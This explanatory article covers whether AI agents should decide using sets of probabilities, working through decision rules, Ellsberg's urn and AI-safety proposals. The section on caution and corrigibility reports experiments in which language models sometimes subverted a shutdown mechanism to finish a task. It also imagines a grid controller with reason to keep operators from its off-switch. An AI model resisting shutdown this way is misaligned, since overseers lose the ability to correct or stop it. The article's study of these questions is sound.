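# Should AI agents act on sets of probabilities when facing unfamiliar situations?

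## Why a single probability can mislead an agent in an unfamiliar situation

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. In most theories of choice, the agent has one probability distribution over the ways the world might be and picks the action with the best average result. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, would instead give the agent a set of distributions and judge each action by its worst average result across the set. They hope that such an agent would act more cautiously in situations unlike those it learned from, and perhaps also accept human correction more readily. The idea of using sets of probabilities is older than AI safety, and philosophers, statisticians and economists have studied it for decades, usually under the name "imprecise probability".

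### The single-prior agent

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment (everything outside the agent) returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well things went. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on the history so far.

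Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, set out a very general Bayesian framework for such agents. The agent starts with a collection of world-models. Each model $\nu$ gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, given the history and the agent's action. The agent also has a prior: a weight $w(\nu)$ for each model, which is its initial degree of belief that this model is the true environment. The weights add up to 1. As evidence comes in, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again:

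$$w(\nu \mid h) \propto w(\nu)\prod_{k} \nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}\, a_k)$$

Here $h$ is the history, and $a_k$, $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the action, observation and reward at step $k$. Under a model $\nu$, a policy $\pi$ has a value $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$, the expected total reward after $h$, with later rewards counting for less. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the policy with the largest weighted average value across models, $\sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$.

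A single-prior agent may be very unsure which model is right, but it averages the models' predictions into one distribution over what will happen next. Suppose it splits its belief evenly between a coin that always lands heads and a coin that always lands tails. It will bet on the first toss exactly as it would with a coin it knew to be fair.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

The usual guarantees for single-prior agents rest on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the models the agent considers. If it is, and the agent gives it some prior weight, then in the long run every other model either comes to agree with it about what the agent will observe or loses its weight. If the true environment is not among the models, Bayes' rule still produces weights, and they can become extreme.

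In an invented example, a delivery robot has trained in warehouses with dry floors and warehouses with wet ones. It has only two models, one for dry floors, where carts slip on 10% of crossings, and one for wet floors, where they slip on 40%. A safe crossing earns 1 point, a slip loses 6, and taking the long way round earns 0. Crossing therefore earns an average of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 points on a dry floor and 0.6 − 2.4 = −1.8 on a wet one.

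Now the robot moves to a warehouse with a polished floor, where carts slip 20% of the time. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained on and the ones it now faces. Crossing the polished floor is worth 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 points, so the robot should go around.

The robot starts with equal weights on "dry" and "wet" and watches 100 other carts cross, of which 20 slip. Each slip divides the odds in favour of "dry" by 4, and each safe crossing multiplies them by 1.5, so the odds end at about 111 to 1 for "dry". The robot is now 99% sure of a false model. It expects to gain about 0.28 points per crossing, so it crosses the floor and loses 0.4 points a trip on average. More evidence makes it surer of the false model, with the odds passing 12,000 to 1 after 200 carts and 40 slips.

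The arithmetic is correct. Bayes' rule favours the model that predicts the data least badly, and the 10% model predicts this floor slightly better than the 40% model does. But the model that predicts better doesn't always lead to the better decision, and here acting on the 40% model would have sent the robot the right way. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) call such agents "confidently wrong" in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

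Giving the robot more models, say one for every slip rate from 0 to 100%, fixes the problem in this example, and a defender of single priors can fairly say that the designer was careless. The dispute is over whether the same fix is available to an agent in the wider world. Aryal and colleagues think it isn't, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, and no collection of models that a computer can handle will include a complete description of all that. People and other machines also react to what they expect the agent to do. Human drivers, for instance, adapt to the known driving style of autonomous cars.

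Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe a sharper version of this difficulty, known in game theory as the grain of truth problem. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. The strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may itself fall outside it, so if Alice plays that strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false. Enlarging the class doesn't obviously help, because the learning strategy for the larger class may fall outside that one too. Kosoy and Pathak note recent progress on finding a natural class that includes its own learning strategy, but they consider the problem still open.

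Cohen and Hutter are less worried about assuming realizability, because they consider the class of all world-models that a computer program could approximate large enough to make the assumption harmless. But nobody can actually carry out the calculation that this class requires. An agent that runs on a real computer will have left some world-models out, so the two positions differ less than they might seem to.

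A set of probabilities lets an agent be right about part of the world without committing itself on the rest. Neither of the robot's models is true of the polished floor, but the slip rate there does lie between 10% and 40%. An agent that believed only this, and judged crossing by its worst case of −1.8, would have gone round. It would also have gone round on a dry floor, giving up 0.3 points a trip until it learned enough to narrow the range. And a range can exclude the true rate, just as a list of models can omit the true model.

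### Risk, ambiguity and Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described the classic case for treating some uncertainty differently. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. You first choose whether to bet on red or on black, for the same prize. Then, with the same urn, you choose whether to bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow".

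Many people prefer red to black in the first choice, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" in the second. They know that the chance of red is exactly 1/3 and the chance of "black or yellow" is exactly 2/3, but they don't know the chances of the other two bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes risk, where the outcome is uncertain but its probability is known, from ambiguity, where the probability is unknown or only partly known. The preferred bets involve risk, and the other two involve ambiguity. Economists also call ambiguity "Knightian uncertainty", after Frank Knight.

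No single probability distribution fits this pair of choices. Let $r$, $b$ and $y$ be the probabilities of the three colours. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers red to black must hold that $r > b$. If the same person prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", then $b + y > r + y$. Subtracting $y$ from both sides gives $b > r$, which contradicts the first preference. The contradiction holds whatever the size of the prize, and it rules out the explanation that the bettor has a precise probability in mind but struggles to put it into words.

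A credal set handles the urn easily. The term comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, and it means a closed convex set of probability distributions that together represent an agent's beliefs. The urn could contain any number of black balls from 0 to 60, which makes 61 possible distributions. "Convex" means that the set also contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it includes its own boundary. Filling in the mixtures gives every distribution with

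$$r = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad 0 \le b \le \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad y = \tfrac{2}{3} - b.$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion. The lower expectation of an action is the smallest expected value that it has under any distribution in the set. For an action with payoff $f$ and a credal set $P$,

$$\underline{E}_P(f) = \min_{p \in P} E_p(f).$$

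With a prize of 1, the four bets come out like this:

| Bet | Lower expectation | Highest expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The maxmin rule, one of several rules for choosing with a set of probabilities, picks the bet with the highest minimum expected payoff. An agent that follows it makes the choices that no single distribution could explain, because the worst case depends on the bet. The worst urn for a bet on black has no black balls, while the worst urn for a bet on "red or yellow" has no yellow balls. An agent with a single pessimistic prior would have to assume the same urn for both choices.

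The set also holds more information than a separate interval for each colour. Black and yellow each have a lowest probability of 0, so someone who kept only those two numbers might conclude that a bet on "black or yellow" could be worth nothing. But the probabilities of black and yellow add up to 2/3 in every distribution in the set, so the bet is always worth 2/3.

The urn proves less than its fame suggests. Some later experiments found the Ellsberg pattern to be rarer than people had assumed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that people who choose this way are applying a habit from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers you a bet has probably arranged the odds. A model in which the bettor has precise probabilities but suspects such a trick yields the same choices. Even if all humans chose this way, it would not follow that a machine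 should. The urn does establish that an agent with a credal set can behave in ways that no choice of prior will reproduce.

### Caution and corrigibility

People have two hopes for such agents that are easy to confuse. One is that the agents will be cautious. A cautious agent avoids an action if it can't predict the consequences well and some of the possible ones are severe, and does something familiar or safe instead. Cohen and Hutter argue that an agent should take a new sequence of actions only when it is quite sure that its model of the world extends to that sequence.

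A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown by its operators without resisting or manipulating them. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits the notion to Soares and colleagues. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon describe a closely related formulation, the shutdown problem, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise does its job competently. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several 2025 language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

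An agent can be cautious without being corrigible (easy to correct), and vice versa. Suppose a power grid controller plans for the worst case and can't predict what its operators will do after they switch it off. If the worst case is a blackout, its caution gives it a reason to keep them away from the switch. A stunt drone that tries any manoeuvre but lands as soon as its pilot orders it to is corrigible but reckless. So evidence that sets of probabilities make agents careful doesn't by itself show that they make agents easy to correct.

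### Who proposes sets of probabilities, and why

The most direct case comes from Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, treats aligning AI with human interests as a problem in learning theory. Kosoy and Pathak describe AIs and their users as agents with only partial information about one another's behaviour and goals, which is the setting where realizability fails. They let each hypothesis describe the environment only in part, using a credal set, and measure the learner against the best result the hypothesis guarantees. Infra-Bayesianism, the broader theory Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, adds an update rule designed to keep an agent's plans consistent as it learns.

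Cohen and Hutter start from a different worry, that designers can't list every bad outcome in a complex environment and so can't simply program an agent to avoid them all. Their proposed agent plans for the worst among its most plausible world-models and sometimes lets a mentor, who may be a human, decide. Cohen and Hutter assume that the truth is among the models. Their proposal addresses unforeseen dangers, and only indirectly the robot's trouble with the polished floor.

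David Dalrymple, known as davidad, brought the idea into Safeguarded AI, a government-funded programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) laid out the original plan, which was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI act only within limits backed by mathematical guarantees. The mathematics was to cover both ordinary probability and Knightian uncertainty because, according to ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), probability alone "lacks sufficient epistemological humility". A system would count as correct only if the probability of harm stayed below an agreed limit under every model in a class, and the call described credal sets as an elegant baseline for combining the two kinds of uncertainty.

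In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had changed the programme's direction because of the speed of frontier AI. Nora Ammann is now the programme's director and Dalrymple its technical advisor. In the revised thesis of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers to be less likely than before, and puts the money into tools for checking mathematically that software and other systems behave as intended. The budget is £59 million and the first applications are in cybersecurity, according to the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann still wants a framework that allows for Knightian uncertainty, and expects the work to finish at the end of 2027. But in both versions of the programme, the classes of models serve mainly to check AI systems. An engineer could verify a controller against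 a whole credal set even if the controller itself used a single prior, or none. The programme therefore gives only indirect support for agents that choose by worst case.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that an AI system will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. They model this uncertainty as an ordinary probability distribution over the human's utility function. They also consider incomplete preferences, where a person can't rank two options, and a later paper by Benavoli and colleagues adds strict priorities, where no gain on the task can outweigh an instruction to shut down. Both papers support building uncertainty into an agent, but neither shows that the uncertainty has to take the form of a credal set.

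Several questions need answers before anyone could recommend this design. A set of probabilities does not by itself determine an action, so which rule should the agent use to choose one? Where does the set come from, and will it widen when the agent meets something new? Does planning for the worst model in the set prevent disasters, or does it mostly produce an agent that does nothing? When would such an agent hand a decision to a human, and would it let its operators switch it off? Can it learn from new evidence without abandoning its own plans, and can a real computer do the calculations? In experiments so far, have such agents done better than a well-built agent with one prior?

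## Rules for choosing when beliefs are a set

Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's servers and must decide what to do about a software update from an unfamiliar supplier. If it acts, installing the update everywhere, the company gains 10 points if the update is safe and loses 20 if it is harmful. If it hedges, installing the update on only a few machines, the company gains 4 or loses 2. It can also ask an engineer, who will get the answer right but take so long that the company gains just 1 point either way. The agent believes that the chance of harm, $q$, lies somewhere between 0.05 and 0.40. (Where such bounds could come from is a separate problem.)

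The expected value is $10(1-q) - 20q = 10 - 30q$ for acting, $4 - 6q$ for hedging, and 1 for asking. All three are linear in $q$, so each action's best and worst values lie at the ends of the range of $q$.

| Action | If safe | If harmful | Value at q = 0.05 | Value at q = 0.225 | Value at q = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −20 | 8.5 | 3.25 | −2 |
| Hedge | 4 | −2 | 3.7 | 2.65 | 1.6 |
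| Ask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Acting is best when $q$ is below 0.25, hedging is best between 0.25 and 0.5, and asking is best above 0.5. A single-prior agent has to pick one value of $q$, and if it picks the middle of the range, 0.225, it acts. An agent that keeps the whole range needs another way to choose, and the proposed rules lead to different choices even in this small problem.

### The worst case, or a mixture of worst and best

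The maxmin rule, which statisticians call Γ-maximin, picks the action with the highest lower expectation:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\ \min_{p \in P} E_p(a)$$

Here the lower expectations are −2 for acting, 1.6 for hedging and 1 for asking, so the agent hedges.

If the agent becomes less sure and raises its upper bound on $q$ to $u$, the worst case for hedging falls to $4 - 6u$. This is below 1 when $u$ is above 0.5, so the agent asks. At $u = 0.60$ the lower expectations are −8, 0.4 and 1. The lower bound on $q$ doesn't affect the choice, so an agent that puts $q$ anywhere between 0.05 and 0.60 asks the engineer, as does one that is sure $q$ is almost exactly 0.60. A single-prior agent that took the middle of the wider range, 0.325, would hedge.

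To many people it seems excessive to look only at the worst case. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested mixing the worst expected value with the best, a rule that Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, writes as

$$\alpha \min_{p \in P} E_p(a) + (1-\alpha)\max_{p \in P} E_p(a),$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the degree of pessimism. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives maxmin. In the update problem acting scores $8.5 - 10.5\alpha$ and hedging scores $3.7 - 2.1\alpha$, so the agent acts if $\alpha$ is below 4/7 and hedges if it is above.

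But a single prior would give the same choices so far. None of the three actions does better when the update is harmful, so a high $q$ is the worst case for all of them, and the maxmin agent chooses as a single-prior agent with $q = 0.40$ would. The Hurwicz agent is equivalent to one with $q = 0.05 + 0.35\alpha$. The equivalence fails if the agent gets a fourth option that does better when the update is harmful. For example, it could spend the day writing a replacement for the software, which loses 10 points if the update is safe and gains 25 if it is harmful. The worst case for that plan is $q = 0.05$, where it is worth −8.25 points, so the maxmin agent still hedges. The agent with a fixed prior of 0.40 expects 4 points from the replacement and starts writing. A prior of 0.30 would make it hedge again, but then the designer is choosing the prior to fit the available actions.

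### Regret

The minimax regret rule compares each action with what the agent could have had. For each distribution in the set, the regret of an action is the gap between its expected value and that of the best action under that distribution. The agent picks the action whose largest regret is smallest:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\ \max_{p \in P}\left[\max_{b} E_p(b) - E_p(a)\right]$$

If $q$ is 0.05, acting is best, and the agent gives up 4.8 points by hedging and 7.5 by asking. If $q$ is 0.40, hedging is best, and the agent gives up 3.6 points by acting and 0.6 by asking. The largest regrets are therefore 3.6 for acting, 4.8 for hedging and 7.5 for asking, so the agent acts.

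The answer also depends on the benchmark. The calculation above compares the agent with someone who knows $q$ but not whether this particular update is harmful. Halpern and Leung (2012), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, use a stricter benchmark, someone who knows how things will turn out. That person would act if the update were safe, for 10 points, and ask if it were harmful, for 1. Against this benchmark the expected regret is $21q$ for acting, $6 - 3q$ for hedging and $9 - 9q$ for asking. The largest values in the range are 8.4, 5.85 and 8.55, so the agent now hedges. "Minimise the largest regret" therefore can't be programmed until the benchmark is specified. The same ambiguity arises when some reinforcement learning researchers train agents to minimise regret.

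Minimising regret does have some appeal, as Halpern and Leung's own example shows. A robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs and has broken either one or ten of them. The client will accept one broken cupcake. Continuing yields 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are, going back yields nothing, and opening the box to check yields 5,001 or −4,999. A maxmin agent abandons the delivery because the other two plans could lose a lot, even though checking would show whether to continue. An agent that minimises regret checks the box, because checking has a largest regret of 4,999, against 10,000 for each alternative. The two benchmarks agree here.

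In the update problem, though, an agent that measures its regret against someone who knows $q$ never asks the engineer. If the lower bound on $q$ stays at 0.05, the agent switches from acting to hedging when the upper bound rises past 0.45, and it keeps hedging however high the upper bound goes, because asking would always risk wasting 7.5 points on a safe update.

An action's regret also depends on which other options are available. Adding the replacement software to the list raises the best value at $q = 0.40$ from 1.6 to 4 and the regret of acting there from 3.6 to 6, so the agent hedges instead of acting. The agent doesn't write the replacement, yet having that option changes its choice between acting and hedging. This seems a bad property for an agent whose options someone else may be supplying. Maxmin avoids this problem because an action's lower expectation doesn't depend on the alternatives.

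### Rules that leave more than one action open

Two other well-known rules only identify actions the agent should avoid. Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an action if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. Peter Walley's rule, maximality, permits an action unless some other action has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

Both rules permit the agent to act, which is best when $q$ is below 0.25, or to hedge, which is best when $q$ is higher. They forbid asking, because hedging is worth at least 1.6 throughout the range. If the upper bound on $q$ rises to 0.60, asking also becomes permissible, but the agent can still act or hedge instead.

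In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example in which three rules permit different choices. One bet pays 1 if an event happens, another pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third option pays 0.4 either way. The probability of the event lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Maxmin selects the sure 0.4, because the expected value of each bet could be as low as 0.25. E-admissibility excludes the sure payment, because at every probability in the range, at least one bet has an expected value of 0.5 or more. Maximality permits all three options, because none has a higher expected value than another at every probability in the range.

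The disagreement disappears if the agent may toss a fair coin to choose between the bets. The toss is worth exactly 0.5 under every distribution in the set, so maximality now rules out the sure payment too, and even a maxmin agent prefers the toss. Walley proved that E-admissibility and maximality always coincide when the agent can randomize among its options and the set of distributions is closed and convex.

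A rule that permits several actions is enough for some purposes. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), for example, lists both rules as ways to work out which labels a classifier can't exclude, and a classifier can give its user more than one label. But an agent has to choose one action, and *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) points out that getting a single value or choice from these rules requires adding a convention for selecting it.

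Hill surveys the candidates, which include sticking with the status quo, choosing at random and deferring the decision. In the update problem, an agent that deferred to the engineer whenever its rule left two or more actions open would ask when $q$ lies between 0.05 and 0.40, even though asking is worse than hedging under every distribution it considers possible. Levi proposes choosing among the E-admissible actions by a further test, such as their security. If security means the lower expectation, the agent hedges in the original problem and asks once the upper bound passes 0.5, just as under maxmin.

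| Rule | q from 0.05 to 0.40 | q from 0.05 to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Single prior at the midpoint | Act | Hedge |
| Maxmin | Hedge | Ask |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | Act | Hedge |
| Minimax regret, benchmark knows q | Act | Hedge |
| Minimax regret, benchmark knows the outcome | Hedge | Hedge |
| E-admissibility or maximality | Act or hedge | Any of the three |

Maxmin is the only rule in the table that makes the agent ask a human when its range of probabilities widens. That may be why it appeals to people who want AI systems to turn to humans in unfamiliar situations. Because the other rules don't have this effect, evidence for maxmin agents doesn't apply to agents with sets of probabilities in general.

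### The axioms behind maxmin

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out exactly which patterns of preference amount to following the maxmin rule. In their framework an act is a function that assigns a lottery over outcomes to each state of the world. The mixture $\alpha f + (1-\alpha)g$ gives, in each state, the lottery from $f$ with probability $\alpha$ and the lottery from $g$ otherwise. They consider six axioms:

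1. *Weak order.* The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
2. *Certainty-independence.* The agent prefers $f$ to $g$ exactly when it prefers $\alpha f + (1-\alpha)h$ to $\alpha g + (1-\alpha)h$, for any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1 and any constant act $h$, meaning one that gives the same lottery in every state.
3. *Continuity.* If the agent prefers $f$ to $g$ and $g$ to $h$, then some mixture of $f$ and $h$ is better than $g$ and another is worse.
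4. *Monotonicity.* If $f$ is at least as good as $g$ in every state, the agent likes $f$ at least as much as $g$.
5. *Uncertainty aversion.* If the agent is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, it likes a mixture of the two at least as much as either.
6. *Non-degeneracy.* The agent is not indifferent between all acts.

An agent satisfies the first five axioms if and only if it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility across some closed convex set of distributions, for some utility function. The sixth axiom makes the set unique.

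Certainty-independence is weaker than the standard independence axiom, which lets $h$ be any act. The standard axiom's counterpart in Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility is the sure-thing principle, which holds that a preference between two acts should not depend on what they pay in the states where they pay the same. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on red and a bet on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. If both paid 1 for yellow instead, they would become bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", so under the sure-thing principle anyone who prefers red to black must also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". A maxmin agent prefers red to black but "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", because the bet on black does worst when the urn has no black balls, and the added payment for yellow covers that case.

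Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the stronger axiom ignores hedging. Half a bet on black plus half a bet on yellow is worth 1/3 whatever the urn contains, although either bet alone could be worth nothing. A constant payment can't hedge a bet, because it doesn't vary with the urn's contents. They therefore require independence only for constant payments.

Maximality ranks one act above another only if every distribution in the set agrees. Hill points out that such a rule keeps the sure-thing principle but gives up completeness instead, so the agent can't rank some pairs of acts. Each sacrifice has its critics, and much of their case concerns inconsistency over time. Schervish and colleagues refute a simpler objection, that a bookmaker could talk such agents into a sure loss. They prove that no finite collection of bets that a maxmin, E-admissibility or maximality agent strictly favours over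 not betting can lose money in every state. Under all three rules, the agent strictly favours a bet over not betting only if the bet has a positive expected value under every distribution in the set. A collection of such bets therefore has a positive expected value under each distribution, so it can't lose money in every state.

The theorem doesn't justify aversion to uncertainty, because it assumes that aversion as an axiom. Hill also cites evidence that people are not always averse to uncertainty. When the balls in an urn can be any of ten colours instead of two, people tend to prefer betting on an urn whose mix of colours they don't know over one whose mix they do.

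### Does the set describe beliefs or caution?

The theorem also doesn't show that the set describes what the agent believes. If you know nothing about an urn of black and white balls, the set that matches your information allows any chance of black from 0 to 1. With that set, a maxmin agent would rather bet on black from an urn with 1 black ball and 99 white ones than from the unknown urn. Narrowing the range to between 0.4 and 0.6 would avoid this absurdity, but Hill asks what would justify it. The narrower range could reflect further information or just a greater tolerance of uncertainty, and the mathematics can't separate the two. For maxmin agents with the same utilities, one agent is more averse to uncertainty than another exactly when its set contains the other's.

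An engineer might raise the server agent's upper bound from 0.40 to 0.60 to report a new danger or just to ask for more caution, and the agent will behave the same way in either case. The reason matters once the agent starts to learn, because evidence about the update should narrow the part of the range that reflects ignorance but is no reason to relax a deliberate safety margin.

The smooth ambiguity rule, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, keeps the two apart. The agent has a second-order probability distribution $\mu$ over the possible distributions $p$, and it ranks actions by

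$$\int \varphi\big(E_p(a)\big)\, d\mu(p).$$

If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the agent behaves like an ordinary single-prior agent whose prior is the average of all the distributions. If $\varphi$ flattens out as values rise, the agent minds a bad expected value under one distribution more than it welcomes an equally good one under another. The more sharply $\varphi$ bends, the closer the agent comes to maxmin. So $\mu$ represents the agent's beliefs and $\varphi$ its caution. However, someone has to supply $\mu$, and people often turn to sets because they don't think they can justify a particular $\mu$.

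Hill has defended another approach, in which the agent keeps a nested family of sets of probabilities, from narrow to wide, and uses a wider one when more is at stake. An agent managing a server could rely on its best guess for a change it can easily undo, and on a much wider set for one it can't.

### Could a single prior do the same job?

Nate Soares has argued that these rules are unnecessary. Take a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, and two bets that each cost 50 cents and pay $1.10, one on heads and one on tails. A maxmin agent refuses the bet on heads because its expected value could be as low as 0.4 × 1.10 − 0.50, a loss of 6 cents, and it refuses the bet on tails for the same reason. But it accepts the two together, which earn 10 cents whatever happens. An agent that maximised expected money with a single probability of heads would accept at least one of the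 bets on its own. It would refuse both only if heads and tails each had a probability below 5/11, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to 1.

Soares replies that a Bayesian agent can still behave this way. It might believe that nature sees the bet and then always chooses the worst coin in the range. Or it might believe that every coin in the range exists in its own part of reality, and care only about the part where its bet has the worst odds. Both agents make the maxmin choices while maximising expected utility.

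He recommends neither agent, and argues that maxmin makes sense only for someone with beliefs or values as strange as theirs. Suppose one tennis player beats another 99 times in 100, but you don't know which is better, and a bookmaker offers you odds of two to one on whichever player you name. A maxmin agent declines, because it might name the weaker player and lose an average of 0.97 per unit staked. This looks absurd, and it would still look absurd if the match were already over and nature could no longer choose the winner.

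The example from Schervish and colleagues suggests a partial answer. If the agent tosses a coin to decide which player to name, it wins half the time no matter who is better, for an average gain of 0.5 per unit. A maxmin agent that counts the toss among its options takes the bookmaker's offer. But it has to stick with the result, because after the toss, the bet on the chosen player looks terrible again under the maxmin rule.

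Soares also objects that maxmin is cautious only about uncertainty the designer has put in the set, and lets the agent gamble freely when the odds are known. This objection is more damaging for anyone who wants maxmin for safety. Suppose a second supplier's update has a long track record, with a 99% chance of gaining 3 points and a 1% chance of losing 100. Its expected value is 1.97 under every distribution in the set, so the maxmin agent prefers it to hedging, which could never lose more than 2. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) raises the same objection to maxmin, maximality and E-admissibility, and concludes that a safe system needs separate protection against severe outcomes whose probabilities are known.

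Soares would put the caution into the utilities. If a harmful update is so bad that the agent ought to hedge, its utility should be lower than −20. At −50, acting is worth −3.5 when $q = 0.225$, so a single-prior agent hedges without any set. This is good advice, and it deals with known risks too, but it can't reproduce the choices in Ellsberg's urn, where every bet has the same prize. For those, Soares needs the agent to believe in the hostile nature or the divided reality and never learn otherwise. An ordinary Bayesian who only suspected that nature was hostile would drop the idea after enough fair results. A single-prior agent can therefore imitate one that uses a set, but only by building the worst-case calculation into its prior or utility function.

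David Dalrymple has offered an example of a choice that he thinks no single distribution can justify. A coin's chance of landing heads is more than 5 percentage points above or below 50%, but you don't know which. You can bet on heads, bet on tails, or bet that a fair twenty-sided die will show at least 12, which has a 45% chance. A very good predictor may have rigged the coin against you, so it seems sensible to choose the die. But whatever probability you give to heads, either heads or tails has a chance of at least 50%, so one of the coin bets looks better than the die.

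Several critics answered with a distribution that does justify betting on the die. It gives probability 1 to the hypothesis that the coin lands opposite to your bet. Then a bet on either side of the coin wins with probability 0, while the die still wins 45% of the time. If you instead give this hypothesis probability $s$, and otherwise have no idea which side the coin favours, a coin bet wins with probability $0.5(1-s)$, so the die is better whenever $s$ is more than 10%.

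Dalrymple objects that this is a family of conditional probabilities, one for each bet, rather than a probability distribution over how the coin lands, and that any complete distribution over bets and outcomes still implies some overall chance of heads. That is true, but an agent has no reason to use the overall chance when its own action affects the result. A driver deciding whether to steer into a wall needs the probability of a crash given that choice, not the overall probability of a crash. The world-models in Cohen and Hutter's framework already condition on the agent's action. The bet is a problem only for an agent that uses the same probability of heads whatever it does.

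If the coin's outcome can't depend on your bet, and you can toss a fair coin of your own to choose between heads and tails, you will win half the time, so the die is a poor choice even by maxmin standards. The bet therefore seems to show less than Dalrymple hoped. A single prior can handle a rigged coin, but only if the designer thought of rigging and gave it enough weight in advance. A maxmin agent chooses the die even if nobody has described the predictor to it, as long as its set is wide enough. If its set had kept the chance of heads between 0.46 and 0.54, it would have bet on the coin and lost.

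## Building the set and widening it in unfamiliar situations

The agent in the server example was given bounds on the chance of harm, but a real agent has to get them from data. For the maxmin rule to produce caution in the right places, the set of probabilities should be narrow where the agent has relevant experience and wide where it doesn't. Statisticians and machine learning researchers have many ways of building sets, but most are better at narrowing them with experience than at widening them in unfamiliar situations.

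### A coin that someone swaps

Peter Walley's imprecise beta model is about the simplest method. Suppose an agent wants to predict whether a coin will land heads. A beta prior with weight $s$ and mean $t$ works like a memory of $s$ earlier flips, a fraction $t$ of which came up heads. Walley doesn't choose a value of $t$. He puts the priors for every $t$ between 0 and 1 in the set. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, each prior gives the next flip a probability of $(k + st)/(n + s)$ of landing heads, so the whole set gives the interval

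$$\left[\frac{k}{n+s},\ \frac{k+s}{n+s}\right].$$

Before any flips, the interval for the probability of heads runs from 0 to 1. With the usual choice of $s = 2$, seven heads in ten flips give [7/12, 9/12]. The width after $n$ flips is $s/(n+s)$, so after 10,000 flips it is about 0.0002.

Now someone swaps the coin. The interval is still 0.0002 wide, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the old flips are relevant to the new coin. Suppose 7,000 of the old flips were heads, and the new coin lands heads only once in its first ten flips. The interval then runs from about 0.6993 to 0.6995. A maxmin agent with this set would make nearly the same bad bets on the new coin as a single-prior agent would.

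The weight $s$ controls how fast the agent learns. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which deals with equipment that fails in several places at once, concludes that an agent with $s = 2$ learns too fast about events that haven't happened yet. In the coin model with $s = 2$, an event that hasn't occurred in 98 trials has an upper probability of only 2%. The paper recommends using a range of values for $s$.

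Giving the priors a range of weights also lets the set widen after surprising data. For example, a set of priors might put the chance of heads between 0.6 and 0.8, with weights equivalent to 2 to 20 flips. Seven heads in ten flips would narrow the interval to between 0.63 and 0.77. One head in ten would widen it to between 0.18 and 0.57. *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (2016) uses this effect to flag conflicts between prior beliefs and data, and notes that it can't occur if the set of priors represents almost complete ignorance, because no data would conflict with it.

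This would help with the swapped coin, but only if the designer had capped the weight of the old flips at about 20. The set also widens only after the agent sees surprising data, which is fine for coins but less so if the first surprise is an accident.

### Starting from total ignorance

It's tempting to avoid all these choices by starting with every possible prior and letting the data do the work. Unfortunately, the agent then never learns anything. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, gives the example of an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly a tenth of them are. If a prior gives "all green" probability $p$, then drawing one green marble (and putting it back) raises this to

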